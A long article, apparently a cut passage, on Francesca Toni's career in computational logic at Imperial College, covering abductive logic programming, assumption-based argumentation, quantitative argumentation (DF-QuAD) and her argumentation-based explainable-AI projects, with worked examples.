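# Francesca Toni's career: from logic programming at Imperial College to argumentation-based AI

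## Pisa, the Imperial PhD and the first work on argumentation, 1990 to 1999

Francesca Toni is Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London, where she founded and leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg). She works on argumentation in artificial intelligence, which studies how a computer can determine whether a conclusion stands, given the objections to it and the replies to those objections. In the 1990s she helped create assumption-based argumentation, one of the field's main formalisms. She later used argumentation to explain the outputs of other AI systems and to let people challenge them.

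Toni meant to study mathematics until her last year of high school, when she switched to computer science because of the "intriguing prospects of AI", according to her Imperial profile, *Francesca Toni*. She received her laurea, the Italian degree, summa cum laude from the University of Pisa in 1990, a date given in ACL Wiki's *User:Ft*. She then moved to Imperial for a PhD under Robert Kowalski, which she finished with the thesis *Abductive logic programming* (1995). Before her Imperial lectureship, she did a brief internship in industry in Japan and held a postdoctoral post in Greece, but her profile gives no dates for either. Papers from 1996 and 1997 list her at Imperial, which is consistent with a Greek post late in the decade but doesn't confirm it.

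Toni worked closely with her supervisor, Kowalski, whose *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists thirteen joint papers with her between 1992 and 1998, most of them on abduction or argumentation. Fujitsu also supported his work on abduction from 1990 to 1995, and several of the joint papers include thanks to the company's research laboratories.

### Rules, failure and hypotheses

Kowalski had proposed using logic as a programming language in 1974. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and if-then rules. To answer a query, the computer works backwards, establishing a rule's conclusion by checking whether its conditions hold. The method suits law, which consists largely of rules, and in 1986 Kowalski, Marek Sergot and four colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

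Such programs rarely list what is false. A railway timetable lists only the trains that run, and a traveller who finds no 3.15 in it concludes that there is no 3.15. Logic programmers call this negation as failure. The computer treats a statement p as false, and writes `not p`, when it cannot prove p from the program. One more fact can overturn that conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a theorem stays a theorem however many axioms one adds. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, and so is default reasoning in general, in which people draw a conclusion when they have no evidence against it and withdraw it if such evidence appears.

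Abduction, the subject of Toni's thesis, is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Take someone who comes in with wet shoes, and a program with two rules and a fact:

```
shoes_wet  if  rained
shoes_wet  if  sprinkler_on
hosepipe_ban
```

Nothing here proves that the shoes are wet, so the computer has to add something to explain why they are. An abductive logic program specifies what it may add. In *Reduction of abductive logic programs to normal logic programs*, Toni and Kowalski (1995) treat as conventional a definition in which such a program has three parts: rules and facts; abducibles, which are the permitted hypotheses (here `rained` and `sprinkler_on`); and integrity constraints, which specify combinations of statements that must never hold at the same time. An explanation is a set of abducibles that lets the computer derive the observation without breaking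 a constraint.

So far rain and the sprinkler explain the shoes equally well. If we add the constraint that `sprinkler_on` and `hosepipe_ban` cannot both hold, the sprinkler is ruled out, because the ban is a fact, and only rain is left. This doesn't prove that it rained, because the constraint only ruled out the one other explanation the programmer had listed.

*Abductive logic programming* (Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, 1992) surveyed the field in 52 pages of the *Journal of Logic and Computation* while Toni was still a doctoral student. Much of the survey covered the general framework, the use of abduction to absorb new information into a body of knowledge, and the links with explicit negation and with truth maintenance (keeping track of which beliefs depend on which). It also contained a new idea about negation as failure, and most of Toni's later work builds on that idea.

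Kave Eshghi and Kowalski had suggested at the end of the 1980s that `not p` is a hypothesis, which the computer adopts as long as no contradiction results. Phan Minh Dung, at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, then worked out which sets of such hypotheses a reasoner could defend. Kakas, Kowalski and Toni recast this process as argument. If `not p` is a hypothesis, a proof of p is an objection to it. That proof may rely on hypotheses of its own, such as `not q`, and a proof of q is then a reply to the objection. Whether p fails now depends on whether `not p` can be defended against the objections to it. An updated version of the survey, also titled *Abductive logic programming*, included work that extended this reading from logic programs to default reasoning in general.

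### Abduction without special machinery

Abductive programs looked more expressive than normal logic programs, which have negation as failure but no abducibles or constraints. In their 1995 paper Toni and Kowalski showed how to translate the first kind into the second. Each abducible gets an opposite. Wherever a rule requires the abducible, the translation requires instead that its opposite fail. The wet-shoes program becomes:

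```
shoes_wet     if  not no_rain
shoes_wet     if  not no_sprinkler
rained        if  not no_rain
no_rain       if  not rained
sprinkler_on  if  not no_sprinkler
no_sprinkler  if  not sprinkler_on
no_sprinkler  if  hosepipe_ban
hosepipe_ban
```

The middle four rules let the computer assume either rain or no rain, and either sprinkler or no sprinkler. The seventh rule replaces the constraint and lets the computer prove `no_sprinkler` outright from the ban. For this step, someone has to choose which member of a forbidden combination to give up. Toni and Kowalski call that member the retractible, and here it is the sprinkler. They also allow for abducibles that hold by default, such as the assumption that a situation persists. These get only one rule of the pair, because the reasoner should adopt them whenever nothing blocks them.

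To show that the translation preserves everything important, Toni and Kowalski proved that the attacks among hypotheses before the translation correspond one to one with the attacks after it. Researchers had proposed many accounts of which hypotheses a program sanctions, and this single proof covers every account that depends only on which hypotheses attack which. Toni and Kowalski knew of no other technique that did this. With the translation, any procedure for answering queries to normal programs can also answer queries to abductive ones.

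The retractible must be an abducible or the negation of one. In her thesis, Toni showed how to rewrite many programs that break this condition. The method does not work when the retractible depends on no hypothesis, because then there is nothing to retract.

The paper's longest example is Kautz's stolen-car problem, in which a driver leaves a car in a car park and the car is later missing. The reasoner first assumes that the car is gone. One objection is that the driver parked it there and parked cars stay put by default. The reasoner answers with the hypothesis that someone stole the car in between. A second objection is that nobody can steal a car from a place where it isn't, so the reasoner adds the hypothesis that the car stayed put until the theft. With these three hypotheses, the reasoner can answer every attack on them. The first objection applies the assumption about parked cars to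 the whole period, while the defence applies it only to the time before the theft.

### Assumption-based argumentation

Toni describes her research as a passage from abduction to argumentation, the form of reasoning that "makes us unearth and resolve conflicts". The two overlapped from the start. In 1993, two years before her thesis, Toni, Kowalski and Andrei Bondarenko of the Russian Academy of Sciences published a first general framework for reasoning with assumptions. Dung joined them for the full account, *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, 1997). The formalism is now called assumption-based argumentation, or ABA.

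ABA starts from any monotonic logic, meaning a formal language with rules of inference. On top of this a framework has:

- a theory T, the sentences that the reasoner takes as given;
- a set of assumptions, Ab, sentences that the reasoner may add to T;
- a contrary for each assumption, which is the sentence that would defeat it.

An argument is a deduction from T and some assumptions. A set of assumptions Δ attacks an assumption α if T and Δ yield the contrary of α, and it attacks another set if it attacks any member of that set. These are the only kinds of attack. The 1993 version had tried to explain contraries as logical inconsistency. In 1997 the four let the user choose them, which is partly why so many different logics fit the framework.

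Two definitions specify which sets of assumptions a reasoner may accept. A stable set does not attack itself and attacks every assumption outside it. An admissible set does not attack itself and attacks every set that attacks it. Both kinds of set must also be closed, meaning that they contain every assumption that follows from them and T. This always holds for logic programs. The three hypotheses about the stolen car are admissible in this sense.

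The paper's running example is the principle that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. As a logic program it is one line:

```
innocent  if  not guilty
```

The reasoner can make two assumptions: `not guilty`, whose contrary is `guilty`, and `not innocent`, whose contrary is `innocent`. If the reasoner adopts `not guilty`, the rule yields `innocent`, which attacks `not innocent`. Nothing attacks `not guilty`, because no rule has `guilty` as its conclusion. So {`not guilty`} is stable and admissible, and the accused is innocent.

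The set containing only `not innocent` is neither stable nor admissible. The assumption `not guilty` attacks it, and it cannot attack back, because guilt cannot be derived from `not innocent` and the rule. This set also does not attack itself, so the weakest semantics that Bondarenko and colleagues consider would accept it, and under that semantics a court could presume against the accused.

Now evidence arrives. Kowalski and Toni (1996), in *Abstract Argumentation*, use a witness who saw the crime, and in the present notation the addition is:

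```
guilty  if  observed_committing_crime
observed_committing_crime
```

The theory now proves `guilty` without any assumptions. Since `guilty` is the contrary of `not guilty`, any set that contains `not guilty` attacks itself. The only stable set is {`not innocent`}, so the conclusion that the accused is innocent no longer follows. The original rule is still there and every earlier inference is still valid, but the reasoner can no longer assume `not guilty`, which the conclusion depended on. This is how ABA gets non-monotonic behaviour out of a monotonic logic.

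A classical logician might write the presumption of innocence as "if not guilty, then innocent". Bondarenko and colleagues identify two faults in this. First, the defence would have to prove that the accused is not guilty, whereas the principle requires only that nobody prove guilt. Second, the classical sentence also implies "if not innocent, then guilty", which gives guilt and innocence the same status, although only innocence should hold by default.

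By the 1990s logicians had built several systems to repair such faults, each with its own notation and its own account of acceptable conclusions. The main result of the 1997 paper is that they are special cases of one framework. The innocence principle shows the pattern:

| Logic | Underlying monotonic logic | Assumption | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Classical logic | ¬guilty | The person is not guilty |
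| Logic programming | If-then rules, applied forwards only | not guilty | Guilt has no proof |
| Default logic | Classical logic plus inference rules for the domain | M¬guilty | It is consistent to suppose the person not guilty |
| Autoepistemic logic | Classical logic | ¬L guilty | The reasoner does not believe the person guilty |
| Non-monotonic modal logics | Modal logic | ¬L guilty | Nobody can show guilt |

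In every row, a proof of guilt defeats the assumption. A sixth system, circumscription, keeps exceptions to a minimum. It fits the common form only under restrictions on the models of the theory. Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge that Lin and Shoham had also looked for such a form by similar methods, with a notion of a complete set of arguments much like a stable set.

### Why a reasoner need not settle everything

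When the authors put the standard semantics of these logics into a common vocabulary, they found that most of the logics used the stable semantics, which they thought was the wrong choice. They called it "unnecessarily opinionated" in argumentation terms, because a stable set must either contain or attack every assumption in the language, even if the assumption is irrelevant to the question at hand.

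Suppose the program about the accused also contains the rule `p if not p`, where p is about some unrelated matter. A set that includes `not p` proves p and so attacks itself. To be stable, a set that leaves out `not p` must attack it, which requires a proof of p, and the only such proof uses `not p`. The program therefore has no stable set, so the stable semantics no longer supports the presumption of innocence, even though the rule has nothing to do with the accused. Under the admissible semantics, {`not guilty`} is still acceptable. Kowalski and Toni also object that checking one assumption under the stable semantics requires computing an entire stable set, which is infeasible in most interesting cases.

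Every stable set is also a maximal admissible set, so I see no disadvantage in using maximal admissible sets instead of stable ones for anyone who accepts a conclusion when a single acceptable set supports it.

Maximal admissible sets also exist more often. Every logic program has at least one, though it may be empty, as it is for the circular program `p if not q`, `q if not r`, `r if not p`. When every chain of attacks in a program ends, the two semantics give the same single set. This is true of the innocence program, with or without the witness, so showing how the semantics differ requires something like the paradoxical rule.

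Bondarenko and colleagues thought the admissible semantics, too, could be improved. They give a small program in which the only attack on a harmless assumption comes from a set that also attacks itself. Common sense suggests ignoring such an attacker, but the definition requires a counterattack. None is available, so the assumption cannot be accepted. Kakas and Mancarella had already proposed less strict semantics for logic programs that handle this case, and the 1997 paper recommends extending them to the general framework.

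Dung introduced the notion of admissibility in his earlier work on logic programs, and published his theory of abstract argumentation separately in 1995. He took arguments and the attacks between them as given, and studied which sets of arguments are acceptable without considering their internal structure. ABA instead builds arguments from rules and assumptions, and derives the attacks from the contraries of those assumptions. Sá, Dvořák and Caminada, who trace the links between logic programming and argumentation, note that many regard Dung's frameworks as the founding work of computational argumentation, and that the frameworks emerged amid the research on negation as failure to which Kakas, Kowalski and Toni contributed.

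### Arguments about law

In their 1996 paper for researchers in artificial intelligence and law, Kowalski and Toni applied the theory to conflicts between rules. In one example, John has murdered Henry and is the beneficiary of Henry's valid will. One rule lets beneficiaries inherit, and another bars murderers from inheriting. When each rule applies only if nobody can show the opposite, each conclusion has an admissible argument, and whichever side speaks first can use its opening claim to defeat the reply. This result is credulous, meaning that a conclusion need hold in only one acceptable set. A sceptical reasoner, who requires a conclusion to hold in all acceptable sets, would draw neither conclusion.

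When rules conflict, courts usually need an answer, and they get it by ranking the rules. In a case that Kowalski and Toni adapt from Prakken and Sartor, European Community law lets a product on sale in one member state be sold in another, while Italian law forbids selling anything as pasta unless it is made of durum wheat. Prakken and Sartor had built priorities into the semantics. Kowalski and Toni put the priority into the rules instead, by adding a condition to only the Italian rule that nobody can show the product to be saleable. The European rule then defeats the Italian one, and the only form of attack is still a proof of the contrary of an assumption.

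The method keeps the theory simple but makes the rules harder to write. Another of Kowalski and Toni's examples has three principles, each overriding the one before: punish thieves, rehabilitate thieves who are minors, and punish thieves who are violent. To express these, they need five rules, two of which exist only to record when another rule is defeated. That is manageable for three principles, but drafting the rules for a statute with dozens of exceptions would be a serious job. In the 1996 paper, Kowalski and Toni illustrate the method with examples but do not test it on a real body of law.

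## Lecturer, professor and founder of a research group, 2000 to 2019

Toni became a lecturer in Imperial's Department of Computing in 2000 and has stayed there since, apart from brief visiting posts in France and Italy. She was still "Dr Toni" in Technology Networks' *EU-Funded ARGUGRID Project Adopts InforSense Integrative Analytics Technology*, an article about a project that ran from 2006 to 2009. She was a professor by her inaugural lecture in 2016, so she was probably promoted between the article and the lecture.

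In 2000 ABA was mainly a theory. It defined which sets of assumptions a reasoner may accept, but a computer still needed a general procedure for finding such a set, and someone still had to supply the rules. Much of Toni's work over the next two decades dealt with these two problems.

### Agents with knowledge, goals and plans

From January 2002 to June 2005 Toni coordinated SOCS (Societies of Computees), a research project to which the European Union contributed 1.707 million euros. It concerned networks of programs that have different owners, can join or leave at any time, and have no central controller. The project called such a program a "computee", short for an agent in computational logic. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists three planned phases of about a year each: formal models, then computational models, then verification and experiments.

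The main product was the KGP agent, which has three parts: a knowledge base (K), goals (G) and plans for achieving them (P). A computee might have the goal of buying a camera at auction, know that bidding closes at noon, and plan to bid at 11.50. If it then observes that the auctioneer has moved the closing time to 11.30, it has to revise the plan. To handle such cases, according to the project's leaflet, SOCS combined temporal reasoning about a changing environment, hypothetical reasoning where information is missing, and argumentation for making decisions. Toni had worked on the last two in the 1990s.

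In a separate model of the society, designers wrote social rules, such as that a winning bidder must pay, and the system derived what each computee ought to do next. It then compared these expectations with what the computees did and reported violations. This check needs no access to a computee's internal reasoning, which matters when computees have different owners.

The researchers built a prototype platform, PROSOCS, and tried it on scenarios from auctions, e-commerce and ambient intelligence (homes and other spaces that respond to the people in them). The EU's CORDIS summary of the results, *For global, open and dynamic computing environments*, mentions only possible applications, so SOCS seems to have ended with a working prototype and no outside users.

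Toni held a Senior Research Fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Leverhulme Trust in 2006-7. She also coordinated a second EU project, ArguGRID, from June 2006 to May 2009. The project worked with the Grid, a way of pooling computing resources across organisations. When a business needed services from several providers, software agents representing the business and the providers would argue and negotiate over which services to combine. CORDIS lists e-business as the project's main application area.

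### A dispute over lasagna

To answer a query in ABA, a computer has to find an acceptable set of assumptions that supports the answer. In papers published in 2006 and 2007, Toni, Dung, Kowalski and Paolo Mancarella developed a way to do this without constructing every possible argument, most of which would be irrelevant to the query. Their method treats the search as a dispute between two imaginary players. The proponent defends a claim, the opponent attacks the assumptions behind it, and the computer constructs arguments only as the dispute requires them.

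Toni's 2014 introduction to the subject, *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, illustrates ABA with someone on a walk whose friend offers round a lasagna. The walker would enjoy it but probably has no fork, and probably has dirty hands:

```
happy       if  good_food and eating
good_food
not_eating  if  no_fork and dirty_hands
```

There are four assumptions. The contrary of `eating` is `not_eating`, that of `no_fork` is `fork`, and that of `dirty_hands` is `clean_hands`. The tutorial uses only a letter for the fourth, whose contrary is `happy`, so `unhappy` is a natural name for it. Can the proponent defend `unhappy`?

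| Step | Move | Proponent's assumptions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proponent assumes `unhappy`. The opponent must prove its contrary, `happy`. | unhappy |
| 2–3 | The opponent uses the rule for `happy`. Since `good_food` is a fact, the attack depends only on `eating`. | unhappy |
| 4 | The proponent chooses `eating` as the assumption to attack, and must prove `not_eating`. | unhappy |
| 5 | The rule for `not_eating` needs `no_fork` and `dirty_hands`. The proponent assumes both. | unhappy, no_fork, dirty_hands |
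| 6–7 | The opponent tries to prove `fork` and `clean_hands`. | unhappy, no_fork, dirty_hands |
| 8–9 | No rule has either as its conclusion, so both attacks fail. | unhappy, no_fork, dirty_hands |

The proponent wins, and the three assumptions in the last row form an admissible set. The computer also returns the arguments on both sides, which can serve as an explanation of the result. If the walker found a fork, the program would gain the fact `fork`, and the opponent could prove it at step 8 without assuming anything. The proponent would have no reply and no other way to attack `eating`, so the defence of `unhappy` would fail.

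The method saves work even in this small case. Eight sets of assumptions contain `eating`, and all of them attack the proponent's set. The proponent counters all eight by answering the one argument they share.

The computer makes two checks during a dispute. First, the proponent may never adopt an assumption that it has attacked, or attack one that it has adopted, because the resulting set would attack itself. Second, when a defence relies on an assumption that the proponent has already adopted, the computer does not defend it again. Suppose assumptions a and b attack each other, and a also attacks itself. The proponent assumes b, the opponent attacks with a, and the proponent answers with b. The second check stops this exchange from repeating forever, and the proponent wins, which is correct because {b} is admissible.

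The computer drops the second check when it uses the grounded semantics, the most cautious of the standard ones. Under that semantics an assumption cannot be part of its own defence, and b is not acceptable.

Whenever the proponent wins, the assumptions it used are acceptable under the chosen semantics. Losing does not prove that the claim is unacceptable, because the proponent may only have picked the wrong rule or attacked the wrong assumption. The computer therefore has to go back and try the alternatives. Even then, Toni and her colleagues guarantee that every acceptable claim has a winning dispute only if the program has no circular rules of certain kinds. By 2014 there were three implementations, CaSAPI, proxdd and grapharg, all written in the logic programming language Prolog.

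### How hard the search can get

Before most of this work on disputes, Toni had helped to show that using admissibility can make reasoning computationally harder. Its supporters had expected it to require less computation than the stable semantics, because someone testing for admissibility can start from the claim and add only what its defence requires. Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni (1999), in *Preferred Arguments are Harder to Compute than Stable Extensions*, examined whether that advantage holds in the worst case.

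They measured difficulty by the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels. Problems in P, below the first level, have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input's size. The first level contains NP, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is slow, and co-NP, the problems for which it can check a counterexample quickly. At each higher level, the checking involves solving problems from the level below. Theorists believe that the levels are different, though nobody has proved it. Methods that work on moderately large NP problems do not work on the hardest problems on the second level.

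The results for two of the logics that ABA covers were:

| Question | Logic programs | Default logic |
|---|---|---|
| Does some acceptable set support the claim? (all three semantics) | First level | Second level |
| Do all stable sets support it? | First level | Second level |
| Do all admissible sets support it? | P | First level |
| Do all maximal admissible sets support it? | Second level | Third level |

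Credulous reasoning, which needs only one acceptable set, has the same computational complexity under admissibility as under stability. The lower complexity in the third row is useless because the empty set is always admissible in these two logics, so the only claims that all admissible sets support are those that need no assumptions.

A sceptical reasoner therefore has to use maximal admissible sets, which are harder to check than stable ones. A computer can confirm that a set is stable by checking it against each assumption outside it, but to confirm that an admissible set is maximal, it must rule out every larger admissible set, and there may be exponentially many candidates.

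In *On the computational complexity of assumption-based argumentation for default reasoning*, Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni (2002) extended the analysis to Theorist, circumscription and autoepistemic logic. They found that in many cases reasoning is harder under the newer semantics than under the stable one. The gap is widest for sceptical reasoning in autoepistemic logic, where the problem is on the fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy with maximal admissible sets and on the second with stable sets. In that logic a program can derive assumptions as well as adopt them, and the dispute procedures in the 2014 tutorial do not cover such programs.

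The hope that the semantics would be easier to compute in general was therefore wrong, but its local search is still useful. A worst-case result describes the hardest programs of a given size, while a query like the one about the lasagna involves only a few rules, however many others the program contains. Later researchers have mostly worked on the cases that need the least computation. Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo, in *Algorithms for Reasoning in a Default Logic Instantiation of Assumption-Based Argumentation*, count ABA among the most-studied formalisms of its kind, but note that most computational work on it concerns logic programs.

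### A research group and a supply of arguments

Toni formed CLArg in 2010. The group's stated aim is to advance the models, systems and applications of argumentation in AI, and its listed topics include frameworks and algorithms as well as fake-news detection, review aggregation, healthcare and law. Applications made the second problem, the supply of rules, more pressing. The 2014 tutorial acknowledges that people usually have to write ABA programs by hand, and recommends testing them piece by piece, as software engineers test code. In January 2019, in *Machine Arguing* (Toni, 2019), Toni was still asking audiences where argumentation frameworks come from and how to combine them with AI that learns from data.

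Argumentation frameworks can be built from text through argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments and the relations between them. In her 2018 talk *From data and rules to argumentation frameworks*, Toni used two hotel reviews as an example. One reviewer recommends the hotel and praises its nice rooms, while the other found the room very dusty. A program first has to decide, for each pair of statements, whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. It can then join the statements into a graph and work out whether the hotel still deserves the recommendation. The group's training data came from texts about films, technology and politics, with 31% attacking pairs, 32% supporting pairs and 37% neither. A program that always answered "neither" would be right 37% of the time, so a useful classifier has to do better than that. Toni and Oana Cocarascu also combined such graphs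 with random forests, a standard machine-learning method, to detect fake reviews.

Existing written rules are another source. In the same talk, Toni used the example of a breakdown policy that covers account holders in any private car they are travelling in. The policy excludes cars not registered to an account holder, unless the account holder is in the car when it breaks down. Mary, an account holder, is in a friend's car when it breaks down. The exclusion seems to apply, but so does its exception, and the system concludes that the insurer should cover her. Kowalski and Toni worked on the same kind of problem with ranked legal rules in 1996.

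The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supported work on decision-making with two grants. Toni was the sole investigator on one of them, TRaDAr (2012 to 2016). According to CLArg's *Projects*, it aimed to produce methods and prototypes that reach decisions by argumentation and show the reasons for them, with case studies in smart electricity and e-health.

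ROAD2H began in 2017, with Toni as co-investigator and technical director. It aimed to help low- and middle-income countries provide universal health coverage, and its partners included King's College London and the China National Health Development Research Center. In a 2018 talk, Toni described a planned system that would draw on treatment guidelines, patients' electronic records and billing data, turn the guidelines into ABA programs, and recommend a treatment with the reasons for and against it. Guidelines suit this approach because they are rules with exceptions, and a patient with two illnesses may fall under two guidelines that conflict.

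### From acceptance to strength

An admissible set either contains an argument or does not, which is too coarse for a design team that wants to know which of two options has the better case and by how much. Toni's work with engineers led to a second kind of framework, in which arguments can support as well as attack each other and each has a starting score between 0 and 1. Researchers now call the general form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A rule called a gradual semantics computes each argument's final strength from its starting score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

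Toni and colleagues in Italy and at Imperial had published an early version for engineering design, the QuAD algorithm, in 2015. Its flaw was that an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have strength 0, then jump to a much higher value when someone added a single, very weak supporter. In *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016), Rago, Toni and colleagues removed the jump with a new algorithm, DF-QuAD.

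DF-QuAD first combines all the attackers into one number, a, and all the supporters into another, s. Two strengths x and y combine as x + y − xy, a third combines with the result in the same way, and an empty group counts as 0. If v is the starting score, the final strength is then:

```
v − v·(a − s)          if a ≥ s
v + (1 − v)·(s − a)    if s > a
```

The score moves towards 0 when the attackers are stronger and towards 1 when the supporters are stronger. The difference between the two groups determines how far it moves. For example, a claim might have a starting score of 0.5, one attacker of strength 0.6 and one supporter of strength 0.8. The supporters lead by 0.2, so the score moves 0.2 of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. If a second attacker of strength 0.6 appears, the attackers' combined strength is 0.84 and the score falls to 0.48.

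The example in Rago and colleagues simplifies a real design problem, whether a building's occupants or a central system should control the ventilation. Every answer and argument starts at 0.5. Two arguments favour the central system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three objections attack the argument about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple, elderly occupants who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is meant for young professionals. The objections reduce that argument to 0.06. The central system ends at about 0.77, and would have reached 0.75 on the energy argument alone. User control has one argument on each side and stays at 0.5. The older algorithm gives the same two results, because nothing in this graph triggers the jump.

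The ranking depends heavily on the starting scores. If the designers gave 0.9 to the argument that user control makes people more satisfied, and 0.2 to the objection that careless users waste energy, user control would rise to 0.85 and rank first. DF-QuAD calculates the ranking from the starting scores, but the designers still have to justify those scores. Another problem is that one supporter of strength 1 cancels out ten attackers of strength 1, because s and a both equal 1 and the claim keeps its starting score.

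Rago and his co-authors compared the two algorithms on engineering design and online public consultation and concluded that either may be appropriate. They also proposed using DF-QuAD to suggest changes to the graph when its ranking contradicts the users' intuition, since the users may have left out an argument.

The original algorithm requires a graph without cycles. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni gave every argument a starting score of 0.5 and allowed cycles, so that two arguments can affect each other's strength. The strengths must then satisfy a set of simultaneous equations. They sketched a proof that a solution always exists and conjectured that it is unique.

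### The inaugural lecture and the conferences

Toni's inaugural lecture was about whether machines can argue, and why they should. In Imperial College London's announcement of the lecture, she wrote that if people are ever to value advice from machines, "we need to empower them to argue". Her examples were general rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly and that it is safer to walk than run during a fire alarm. Her claim does not hold for all advice, since drivers follow a satnav without being given reasons. It is more convincing for medical treatment, one of the applications she discussed, because doctors may disagree and the patient bears the consequences.

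By then she had spent a decade helping to organise the field's conferences and workshops. She was a founding member of the steering committees of the CLIMA conferences on computational logic in multi-agent systems and the COMMA conferences on computational models of argument. Her page at Imperial College London lists her as programme chair of the sixth and seventh CLIMA meetings. She held the same role at the first workshop on the theory and applications of formal argumentation in 2011 and at the first conference on agreement technologies in 2012.

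She later chaired the programmes of two larger and older conferences, ICLP 2015, on logic programming, and KR 2018, on knowledge representation and reasoning. Argumentation in AI had grown out of these two fields. Her own interests were already moving towards systems that learn from data. With Rago and Cocarascu, she had turned a film recommender's predictions into a graph of arguments that showed users which argument most supported a recommendation. She ended her 2018 talk by asking whether the future lay in "machine arguing for explainable AI".

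## Research chair, European grant and explainable AI, 2020 to 2023

Toni's systems of the 2010s could give reasons for their conclusions because they were built from rules and arguments. A deep neural network, which may have millions of weighted connections, provides no such reasons, and even its designers often cannot explain a particular output. Around 2018 Toni began to ask whether argumentation could explain such networks too.

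On 25 April 2018 Toni opened explAIn, a one-day workshop at Imperial with speakers from DeepMind, Fujitsu and University College London. The programme, Imperial College London's *Explain AI@Imperial Workshop* (2018), contrasted experts, who may have to justify a system's output where safety is at stake, with ordinary users, who may trust a film recommendation more if it comes with a reason. In her opening slides she listed three purposes of explanation, taken from Wachter and colleagues: to show why a system reached a conclusion, to give people grounds to contest it, and to show what would have to change for a different result. Argumentation has most to offer for contesting a conclusion, because a person who disagrees needs a specific reason to attack.

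She gave a simpler motive in an interview for Silverman, in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*: people are used to arguing, so "it seems natural to use argumentation as a methodology for constructing explainable AI". Her group's film recommender already used argumentation. If a user replied that directors didn't matter to them, the system would give every director less influence on later recommendations. The group had designed that recommender as a graph of arguments from the start, but for a neural network somebody has to derive the graph.

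### The posts and the grants

From 2018 to 2021 Toni was a founding co-director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, which King's College London runs with Imperial. UKRI is the British government's research funder. According to King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), the centre planned to train about 65 doctoral students in five yearly intakes, starting in September 2019. They would study model-based AI, in which developers write down an explicit representation of a system that people can inspect and verify. Argumentation was one of the core subjects.

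In 2020 the Royal Academy of Engineering appointed Toni to a research chair in argumentation for interactive explainable AI, co-sponsored by the bank J.P. Morgan. The scheme supports academics for five years while they do research that meets an industrial partner's needs, and Imperial College London dates her term from October 2020 to September 2025. The planned systems might help banks to fight money laundering and customers to make better investments. According to Idle, in *DoC researcher funded to collaborate with industry on world-leading AI research*, existing methods only gave explanations from machine to human, while Toni's machines would also take questions and feedback.

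She also founded Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI. Imperial says the centre's scope ranges from explanation methods to human-computer interaction and the social sciences, with applications in healthcare, finance and law. Francesco Leofante, who directs Imperial's REAL Lab, is now a co-director of the centre.

Her largest grant of the period was 2.5 million euros from the European Research Council for Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations, or ADIX (project 101020934). The project's term was October 2021 to September 2026. In Brogan's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*, Toni said that transparency "will enable users to better trust AI". A good explanation should also show users when to stop trusting a system.

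The proposal, which appears in CORDIS's *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI*, had two complaints about existing explanations. They were shallow, linking inputs to outputs with little about what happens in between, and they were static, giving people little chance to answer back. ADIX had three parts:

- argumentative abstractions, which represent the inner workings of a model as a graph of arguments;
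- explanatory exchanges, in which a person and a machine question each other's arguments;
- argumentative wrappers, which use people's feedback to revise the outputs.

### Turning a network into arguments

A neuron in a network adds up signals from the neurons before it. Connections with positive weights raise its activation, and those with negative weights lower it. These effects resemble support and attack, so one can treat each neuron as an argument and each connection as a relation between arguments. The result is a QBAF, the kind of scored graph that Toni's group had developed for engineering design.

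Such a graph would have one argument for each neuron in the network, too many for anyone to read. The group's method, SpArX, therefore clusters the neurons and treats each cluster as one argument. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the resulting graph can serve directly as a picture of how the network works.

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) sets out rules for how a person can dispute such a graph with the machine. The machine and the person each have a private graph with private scores. They add attacks and supports to a shared graph, and each learns any argument the other contributes. Each also chooses a starting score for a newly learned argument, in effect deciding how far to trust it. A party that gives the claim a final strength above 0.5 is in favour of it, and one that gives it a strength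 below 0.5 is against it. The parties reveal which side they are on but not their scores. The exchange succeeds when both are on the same side.

The paper's worked example uses letters for the arguments, but suppose the claim is that a film is worth watching. The machine and the person both have the objection that the acting is weak and the supporting point that the story is strong. Only the machine has the argument that critics disliked the lead actor, which supports the objection. Only the person has the arguments that a friend admired the acting, which attacks the objection, and that the writer's last film was excellent, which supports the point about the story.

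The machine gives the claim a starting score of 0.7. It starts the objection about the acting at 0.8, and the critics raise that to 0.92. The point about the story has a strength of 0.4. The objection is therefore stronger by 0.52, so the DF-QuAD rule lowers the claim's score by 52%, to 0.336. The person's scores and extra arguments bring the claim to 0.712, so the person and the machine disagree.

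| Move | Machine's strength for the claim | Person's strength for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The machine objects to the acting, and the person cites the story | 0.336 | 0.712 |
| The machine adds the critics' view, which the person scores at only 0.2 | 0.336 | 0.648 |
| Option A: the person cites the friend who admired the acting | 0.42 | 0.648 |
| Option B: the person cites the writer's last film instead | 0.546 | 0.648 |

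Option A uses the person's stronger argument (0.6 against 0.5), but it fails. The machine gives the friend's opinion a score of 0.6, which exactly cancels the critics' 0.6, so the objection returns to its starting score of 0.8 and still outweighs the story. Option B raises the machine's strength for the story from 0.4 to 0.7, which reverses the machine's stance.

The person cannot see the machine's scores, but can estimate the effect of each option by trying it on the shared graph using their own scores. They would estimate that the writer's last film raises the claim's strength by 0.24, and that the friend's opinion raises it by 0.216. If the person had trusted the critics more, scoring their view at 1 instead of 0.2, the person's strength for the claim would have fallen to 0.432, and they would have agreed with the machine.

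### A thousand simulated disagreements

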